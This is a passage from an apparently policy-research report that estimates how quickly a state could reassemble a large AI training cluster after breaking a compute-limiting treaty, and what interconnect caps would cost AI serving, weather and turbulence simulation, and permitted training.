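*MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate, of less than half an hour. But a state does not have to repair everything before it starts training. When Khashab and colleagues disabled a tenth of the links in a 60-server test network, bandwidth fell by only 11 per cent. Engineers could therefore switch off the bad links, begin training and repair the links during the run.

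A state that had kept its chips in service would also face fewer early failures. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that many training jobs on newly introduced accelerators failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun. Chips that have run inference for a year have already gone through this phase, and their owner will have replaced the worst of them, so most new faults would be in the network.

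### Parts on order

A state that already had chips and powered halls would most need to buy switches and optical transceivers. In May 2026, the president of Arista, a large switch maker, described lead times of 52 weeks, apparently for the components in its products (Farhath, 2026, *ANET Stock Sinks After CEO Says Chip Shortages Will Weigh On Margins*). *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* (Cooney, 2026) reported signs of improvement by August, although the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that supplies might stay tight until 2028.

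Transceivers are scarce because the lasers inside them are in short supply. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) reported that lead times for one common type of laser extended beyond 2027, after Nvidia had reserved much of the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO says the indium phosphide shortage will become worse than memory* cites a market forecast from April 2026 that put demand for transceivers about 30 per cent above supply.

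These lead times measure how long buyers wait behind earlier orders, and a government can have its own orders filled first. TrendForce expected factories to ship nearly 63 million of the fastest transceivers in 2026, or about 173,000 a day. The standard network described earlier uses six transceivers per accelerator, so a 100,000-chip cluster needs about 600,000, or three and a half days of world output. A country whose factories make a tenth of the total could seize enough in five weeks.

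Electrical transformers and cooling equipment hardly matter if a state's chips are still in their original halls, but they become important if it has to gather chips at a new site, since a large transformer can take a year or more to arrive. The Information describes how companies have got around such waits: Microsoft took over a substation that a utility had built for an abandoned Foxconn factory, xAI bought refurbished aircraft engines to generate electricity, and Meta housed chips in tents. Other states would have a good chance of noticing the engines and tents. For halls without liquid cooling, Meta placed four portable cooling racks beside every 72 chips, which uses more floor space but avoids rebuilding the hall.

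### Five starting points

The estimates below cover the time from a decision to break out to a working cluster of 100,000 accelerators. The low end of each range assumes the state has already prepared.

| Starting point | Reassembly time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in software | 1 day to 2 weeks | Inferred from tests of new equipment |
| Switches and cables removed but kept on site | 3 weeks to 3 months | Low end close to the time measured at Colossus, high end inferred |
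| The same parts held elsewhere | 1 to 4 months if the state can fetch them, 2 to 15 months if it must replace them | Inferred, except that the speed of seizing parts is guessed |
| Chips spread over many sites | 1 to 4 months with an empty powered hall ready, 4 to 25 months without | Inferred with a hall, measured on new projects without one |
| Chips destroyed | 6 months to 3 years if chip factories still work, a decade or more if they do not | Guessed |

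For the second row, the main job is cabling. A network for 100,000 accelerators has about 300,000 links. Suppose that a technician needs ten minutes to fit and check each one, and that 300 technicians work ten hours (600 minutes) a day. The work then takes

300,000 × 10 / (300 × 600) ≈ 17 days.

This is close to the 19 days at Colossus, where crews also had to install the racks. If technicians test each section as they finish it, the cluster could be ready in about three weeks. With only 100 technicians, the cabling takes 50 days. Releasing the hardware adds a week and testing at the end adds four, for a total of about 12 weeks. The ten-minute figure and the crew size are guesses, so the agreement with Colossus is only weak evidence for the estimate.

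The third row depends on whether the state can retrieve its equipment. If the parts are in a domestic depot, retrieving them adds a few days of transport and perhaps some time to inspect the switches. If they are abroad and the custodian refuses to return them, the state's fastest option is to seize new parts or take parts from its ordinary data centres. If the transceivers take five weeks and the switches take no longer, the state could have a cluster about eight weeks after its decision. If it waits 52 weeks for a normal delivery and then needs 12 more to release, install and test everything, the total is 64 weeks, or about 15 months.

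The range for scattered chips is wide because supplying power takes much longer than moving the racks. If an empty hall with enough electricity were available, crews could move the racks in a week or two and connect some while others were still arriving. Without such a hall, the 122 days at Colossus are a reasonable minimum, and the 25-month average for grid-connected sites is a reasonable guide to a slow case. If fast fibre linked the sites, the chips would not need to be moved, and the time would be closer to that in the second row.

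The last row has the weakest support. A state with its own advanced factories could redirect their output to the new cluster, but the factories would also need high-bandwidth memory, which Tom's Hardware describes as sold out for 2026. Even with supplies arriving, the Abilene site took about six months to go from its first chips to 100,000. The decade figure is Scher and colleagues' estimate for a world that has also dismantled its chip industry.

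The invented durations used earlier are mostly plausible. Seven weeks for a monitored data centre without its backend network is within the second row's range, and 26 weeks for switches stored abroad is within the third row's. The estimate of 14 weeks for scattered chips at a new site looks too short, since Colossus took more than 17 weeks with a building already standing. Fourteen weeks is realistic only for a state that has secretly prepared the power supply.

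Software limits add days to a rebuild, and removing the network adds weeks or a few months. Keeping parts in foreign custody can add most of a year, but only if the state cannot make or seize them. Dispersing the chips adds months or years when there is no powered hall to receive them and no fast fibre between the sites. Destruction is the only measure likely to add years regardless of what the state has stockpiled, though the delay also depends on how quickly factories can make replacements.

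### Rehearsals, requisitions and missing engineers

Preparation shortens the times in the middle rows most. A state that had hidden switches and transceivers would move from the third row to the second. A state could also rehearse by removing and refitting the network in one hall, perhaps calling it maintenance, and then use the same crews everywhere. Repetition seems to help, since xAI added its second 100,000 chips in 30 fewer days than its first. However, part of that gain must have come from the site already existing, and rehearsal cannot shorten the wait for cables.

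Wartime priority helps much more with parts that domestic factories already make than with imports. Tom's Hardware reports that the indium phosphide wafers used in many transceiver lasers come largely from China under export licences, and that the United States makes few. The US government could therefore run short of wafers even if it seized every transceiver factory in the country. China would face a similar problem with American-designed switch chips.

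Exporters could also withdraw their engineers from a state that had just broken a treaty. The OLMo 2 paper calls hardware vendors indispensable during testing, and in Batam Nvidia's staff worked with Oracle's to find the causes of faults within hours. The necessary skills would probably fade under a long cap, because few people have ever run a training job on 100,000 chips. Meta says it reduced interruptions to its training jobs about fiftyfold by working with partners and the rest of the industry. A team that had only served finished models for five years would have to relearn some of these skills.

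Sabotage could lengthen any of the rebuild times, but the added delay would depend heavily on the target. Damaged cables would delay the state little, because it could route traffic around them. An attack on the substation would stop the whole site, possibly until a new transformer arrived.

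## What the limits would cost science and AI services

Interconnect limits could hamper both AI services and science. Companies move large intermediate results between chips to make answers faster and cheaper, and scientists use the same accelerators for simulations that exchange data almost as constantly as training does. Advocates of the limits expect almost no effect on AI services because prompts and answers are tiny compared with gradients, but that comparison leaves out the intermediate results.

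### Why one answer takes many chips

A chip generating answers spends most of its time reading weights from memory. One read can serve many users, so operators process requests in large batches. Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches, because each token uses only a few experts and a small batch would leave most experts idle. Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips, a method called expert parallelism. Each chip stores fewer weights, which leaves memory for more conversations, and receives tokens from all the other chips in the group.

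DeepSeek serves its V3 model this way. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), it uses groups of 32 H800s to read prompts and groups of 144, in 18 servers, to write answers. Zhao and colleagues calculate the traffic for a chip that handles 32 tokens at a time. In every layer it has to exchange

3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 values ≈ 6 megabytes,

or about 370 megabytes over the model's 61 layers. DeepSeek's network links, at 50 gigabytes a second, limit each user to 67 tokens a second at best. Inside a rack of 72 GB200s, where each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second, the theoretical ceiling is about 1,200.

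Suppose a group of chips using expert parallelism is split across two racks under Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes a second per rack. If half the traffic crosses between the racks, each new token takes almost two minutes, and a 500-token answer takes 15 hours. Expert parallelism therefore has to stay inside a group of chips with fast links, and the harm a limit does depends on how large it allows that group to be.

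The best measurements come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), in which the developers of the serving software SGLang report running DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. With 72 chips generating answers, half as many as DeepSeek uses, each server produced 6.6 per cent less than DeepSeek's own figure, although LMSYS simulated one of DeepSeek's speed-ups instead of running it. With groups of 16 chips, each server produced less than a fifth as much as with 72. LMSYS attributes most of that gap to the 72-chip version's batches, which were four times as large, but the 16-chip version also lacked other improvements, so the comparison overstates the effect of group size.

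Some newer designs need fewer chips. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes a model designed together with its serving system so that it needs only 32 chips to generate answers. It gives the figure for DeepSeek-V3 as 320, the number in DeepSeek's original design. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes serving DeepSeek-R1 on small groups of H20s, partly to limit the number of chips a fault would affect. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) lists separate setups for quick answers and high volume.

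| Design | Chips writing answers together | Fits in a 72-chip rack? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, original design | 320 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, later deployment | 144 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, SGLang version | 72 | Yes |
| Step-3 | 32 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high volume | 32 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, quick answers | 16 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 on H20s | 16 | Yes |

A limit between 72-chip racks would thus reduce the performance of this part of the service by a few per cent. A limit between older eight-chip servers would be far worse, because DeepSeek-V3 would not fit on one of them. The model takes 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Owners of such servers would need groups that span several servers, like the 128-chip pods that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

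### Conversations that change racks

Reading a prompt takes mainly arithmetic and writing an answer takes mainly memory bandwidth, so many operators give the two jobs to separate machines. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, says this split and wide expert parallelism can considerably improve performance per dollar.

The split creates heavy traffic, because the machine that reads the prompt has to send its KV cache to the machine that writes the reply. The cache holds intermediate results for every token, which the model uses each time it writes another. A token of text takes two bytes, but Zhao and colleagues put its cache entry at about 70 kilobytes in DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes in Llama 3.1 405B. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek's cache is 2.2 gigabytes. Sending it would take up a rack's whole connection for 18 seconds under Lucid's cap and for almost four minutes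 at 10 megabytes a second.

Engineers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured how fast different models produce these caches. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a server with eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 generated about 60 gigabits a second while reading 32,000-token prompts. Newer hybrid models, which keep a full record of the conversation in only some of their layers, generate much less, and one with a trillion weights produced 3.2 gigabits a second per server. But nine such servers, which together have as many chips as a rack, would still produce 29 gigabits a second, far above Lucid's cap of one gigabit a second.

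Under any of the proposed caps, both jobs would therefore have to stay in the same rack or group. *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes a system that sends long prompts to a separate cluster of faster chips and handles about 15 per cent more requests than a single cluster of equal cost. The engineers calculated this gain from measured speeds and did not run a full service. If an operator lost both this gain and the 6.6 per cent from smaller expert groups, the same service would need roughly 23 per cent more hardware. This estimate is probably too high for most operators, since few divide the work between distant clusters.

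Long conversations could require much more computation. An AI agent writing a program may make a hundred requests in one session, each adding to the same text. If each request adds 1,000 tokens and the rack still has the earlier cache, the model reads 100,000 tokens in all. If every request goes to a rack without the cache, the model rereads the whole conversation each time, for a total of about five million tokens.

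Lucid Computing's random routing would have this effect. The company allowed for the repeated text when it set its cap, and found that the network could carry it. But when it claimed that operators would not notice the cap, it did not account for the fiftyfold increase in reading. Operators could avoid most of that increase by returning each session to the same rack. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that the cache would still be missing from the answering machine's memory for 7.6 per cent of requests. If the rack had to rebuild the cache each time, the example would require reading 476,000 tokens, nearly five times the minimum. Extra memory in the rack would reduce that number.

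However, a fixed route for each session would also give a secret training run a stable path between racks. By Lucid's formula, this could cut the run's slowdown from about 377 times to 25 times.

### Racks built to work together

Hardware makers are both fitting more work into a single rack and splitting work between racks. Nvidia's current Vera Rubin rack has 72 chips and 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, over 50% more memory than the GB200 rack, so larger models and more caches fit inside one group. Nvidia also sells a companion rack for agents that need very fast answers, the Groq 3 LPX, which entered full production in August 2026. In one arrangement, the Vera Rubin rack handles the part of each layer that draws on the earlier conversation, the LPX rack handles the rest, and the two exchange intermediate results for every token.

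For a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, at two bytes per value, this exchange takes about 850 kilobytes each way per token. Serving a single user 400 tokens a second would take 340 megabytes a second, nearly three times what Lucid would allow a whole rack. Nvidia claims the combination handles up to 35 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 rack at that speed. Part of the gain comes from the newer main rack. The figure also applies only to very fast service, so users who could accept slower answers would lose much less.

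Nvidia also lists an arrangement that a cap might permit, in which a small model on one rack drafts several tokens ahead and the large model on the other checks them. In its simplest form, only the drafted tokens have to pass between the racks. Alternatively, the parties could treat the linked racks as one permitted group. The LPX rack has only 128 gigabytes of working memory, so a trillion-weight model at half a byte per weight would need about four of them beside the main rack.

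### Loading models and sending pictures

Operators also have to load a model onto each rack. At 125 megabytes a second, loading a model of six trillion weights takes about 13 hours at one byte per weight. An operator that replaced the model once a month would lose under two per cent of the rack's time. At 10 megabytes a second, loading would take a week, or almost a quarter of the month. Operators could no longer switch racks between models as demand changes during the day. Lucid's rack has about 17 terabytes of slower memory that could hold a spare copy for restarts, although a power cut would erase it.

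On Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, pictures and video stayed within a limit of one megabyte a second, but pictures peaked near 700 kilobytes a second, so faster models could use up the remaining margin. A high-definition stream takes about five megabits a second. If racks could generate video as fast as people watch it, each rack could serve 200 viewers under Lucid's cap, 16 under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, and one under a cap of one megabyte a second.

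The prototype also ran without KV caching and other methods that production services use to save time. Its results are therefore encouraging for user-facing traffic, but they don't cover the heavier traffic between machines.

### Simulations that cannot wait for the network

Scientific simulations are harder to accommodate. A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and calculates how wind, heat and moisture change in each one at every time step. Each cell depends on its neighbours, so a rack handling one region needs the latest values from the edges of neighbouring regions before it can calculate the next step.

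A rough example shows the effect of a cap. Suppose that a global model with a three-kilometre grid and 100 vertical levels runs on 20 racks and makes a ten-day forecast in two hours. Each rack covers a square of about 1,680 by 1,680 columns. If it sends a strip three columns wide along each side, with ten 8-byte quantities per cell, the traffic per step is

4 × 1,680 × 3 × 100 × 10 × 8 bytes ≈ 160 megabytes.

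At 20 simulated seconds per step, the forecast takes 43,200 steps, and each rack has to send about seven terabytes.

| Arrangement | Time for a ten-day forecast |
|---|---|
| 20 racks, no cap | 2 hours |
| 20 racks, 125 megabytes/s each | 18 hours |
| 20 racks, 10 megabytes/s each | 8 days |
| 20 racks, 1 megabyte/s each | 81 days |
| One rack, no traffic to others | 40 hours |

The last row shows the upper limit on the slowdown. If a simulation fits in one rack's memory, scientists can always run it there, so a cap can slow it by a factor no greater than the number of racks it would otherwise use. But a forecast that takes 40 hours to compute is of little use for predicting tomorrow's weather. Real models also exchange data several times per step, which would slow the runs in the middle rows further.

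Some simulations of turbulence and materials use large Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves of different lengths. Each wave depends on every point of the grid, so each rack has to send nearly all its data to the others. A turbulence simulation with 8,192 points along each side of a cube and three 8-byte velocities at each point needs 13 terabytes for the velocities alone. With its working copies, it needs several racks. If it is spread over eight, each rack has to send 1.4 terabytes for one transform. That is about the size of DeepSeek-R1's gradient, and a simulation may need thousands of transforms. Under Lucid's cap, each transform would take over three hours. No limit on the volume of traffic could allow this work while blocking ordinary training.

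Delay slows other codes more than low bandwidth does. In many simulations of flowing liquids, a change in pressure at one point affects the whole fluid at once. The program finds the pressure by repeated approximation, and after each attempt all the chips add up a few numbers to check how close the result is. If a simulation needs 20 million such sums, an extra millisecond for each adds five and a half hours, even though the messages contain only a few bytes. A device that inspects or queues traffic between racks could easily add that much delay to each sum.

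Molecular simulation is also sensitive to delay, since following a protein for a microsecond takes about 500 million steps. But nearly all of this work would fit inside one rack, because simulating even a billion atoms takes only a few hundred gigabytes of memory, and most researchers study far fewer.

Evidence from real networks is old and only roughly comparable. In 2010, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran scientific programs on Amazon's cloud, which then connected its machines by ordinary Ethernet. The programs ran about 20 times slower than on a supercomputer of the time, and those that communicated most between machines did worst. The processors also differed, so the network caused only part of the gap. In *Compute Can't Handle the Truth*, Jung (2025) extends a study of AI data centres to scientific programs and argues that they too would benefit from closer links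 between processors and memory. Jung's employer, Panmnesia, develops such links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's July 2026 tests did not include weather simulation or any other non-AI work, so the harm to science from an actual limit remains unmeasured.

### The chips that scientists share with AI

How much science a limit would affect depends on how many scientific machines use AI chips. About half of the systems in the November 2025 TOP500 ranking of supercomputers had accelerators, including nine of the top ten. Those nine contained about 235,000 accelerators, mostly from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Their combined 16-bit speed was equivalent to that of roughly 175,000 H100s, slightly less than that of the Colossus cluster alone in March 2025. Most of this capacity serves public science, though one of the nine belongs to Microsoft's cloud and another to the oil company Eni.

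A limit on AI chips would affect daily weather forecasts less than research on the climate at scales of a few kilometres. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Britain's Met Office and the US weather service still ran their main physical models on ordinary processors, which the limit would not cover. Switzerland's forecasts were an exception. The climate research relies on the largest accelerator-based supercomputers.

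Newer methods may also reduce the limits' effect on weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, an AI model that predicts the weather ten days ahead, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's chips and makes a forecast on one chip in under a minute. But GraphCast was trained on decades of weather data reconstructed with a conventional physical model, so forecasters would still need some large simulations.

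### Training that a treaty would permit

Like many scientific and medical models, GraphCast can easily be trained inside one rack. The largest run permitted under MIRI's draft would also fit, since a GB200 rack could complete it in 40 days and, on Lucid's assumptions, has enough fast memory to train a model with up to 1.7 trillion weights. Owners of older chips would be worse off, since a single server with eight H100s would need four years for the same run.

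If the cap were higher, limits on links between racks would start to slow permitted training. A permitted run of 10²⁵ operations would take one rack 13 months, while ten connected racks could finish it in 40 days. A hospital consortium or safety institute training a model of this size would therefore need an exemption from the limits on links, even though the treaty allowed the training itself.

Research could suffer even when it needs only one rack. Lucid Computing's pods accept only requests and return only answers, which the company calls the most burdensome part of its design for developers. Fine-tuning, interactive debugging and experimental code would have to move elsewhere. Safety researchers often need more access than this, because they study a model's intermediate results or retrain it to see what changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that their tests did not include experiments,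 which they say account for a significant share of chip use.

Data centres designed to protect models from theft by foreign governments face the same difficulty. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects.

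### What each exemption gives back

The simplest remedy is to exempt scientific machines and inspect them more closely. A weather service runs the same few programs on a fixed timetable, so inspectors could learn what normal use looks like. That would be harder at a university supercomputer, which may run programs supplied by thousands of users. The hardest case is El Capitan, the top machine in the November 2025 ranking. The United States uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons and would not allow foreign inspectors to examine its software.

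An exempt supercomputer could also be used as a training cluster without further construction. El Capitan has about 44,500 accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100, and could complete the 10²⁷-operation run used throughout these examples in about 260 days. If training algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years El Capitan could match that run's result in a month. The parties could limit this risk by capping the total capacity of exempt machines in each country and lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

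Larger permitted groups would help almost everyone. With 1,024 chips, about 14 racks, an operator could run every serving design in the table above, produce the example forecast in about three hours, and complete a permitted training run of 10²⁵ operations in four weeks. But a run of 10²⁷ operations would take eight years, compared with 110 on one rack. Low-communication training would also speed up. In the earlier trillion-weight example, a cap of 10 megabytes a second per rack slowed training tenfold, but if 14 racks could pool their allowances, the slowdown would be only 1.6 times. Limiting the whole group to 10 megabytes a second would prevent this speedup but leave each rack too little bandwidth for pictures.

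Larger groups would also shorten a breakout, because operators would keep more of the training network. In the standard three-layer network for 65,536 chips, a group of 1,024 uses the lower two layers. Operators would remove only the top layer, which has a fifth of the switches and a third of the links. If rewiring the complete network takes 17 days, rewiring the top layer would take about six.

Operators could misuse scheduled periods of full bandwidth to exchange training updates, especially if the periods were frequent. Scher and Thiergart suggested one every 48 hours for loading models. At ten seconds per training step, that would allow an exchange only every 17,280 steps, a far longer interval than the 500 steps that researchers have tried with DiLoCo. Hourly periods would allow one every 360 steps. Periods for loading can therefore be rare and short, and inspectors could allow data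 to flow only inwards.

Simulations need the network for hours at a time. If it is open for h hours a day, ordinary training can use those hours, and the limit slows it by at most a factor of

24 / h.

Switching the network on for two hours a day to run a forecast would cap the slowdown at a factor of 12, and switching it on for an eight-hour research shift would cap it at a factor of three. The network would also have to stay installed, so a state that quit the treaty could switch it on permanently without delay.

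Limiting chips to high-precision arithmetic would preserve most of the protection against training. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI models work well with 16 or 8 bits. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed. If the parties disabled the low-precision circuits but left the network intact, 200,000 chips would need almost five years for a training run that otherwise takes 58 days, and each model weight would take eight times as much memory.

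American export rules have had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues say that Nvidia complied by reducing the H800's 64-bit performance as well as its link speed, which left the chip well suited to AI and poorly suited to simulation. Chip designers have also begun to devote less space to 64-bit circuits and to emulate 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision circuits, a method this restriction would block. AI weather models would also stop working on the restricted machines, though they could run elsewhere.

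How long the restriction delays a breakout depends on how the manufacturer implements it. A state could reverse a setting in the chip's software within days and would then have both the chips and the network for training. If the manufacturer left out the low-precision circuits, the state would need new chips. Scientific computing is a small market compared with AI, so governments would probably have to pay for a chip that lacks those circuits.
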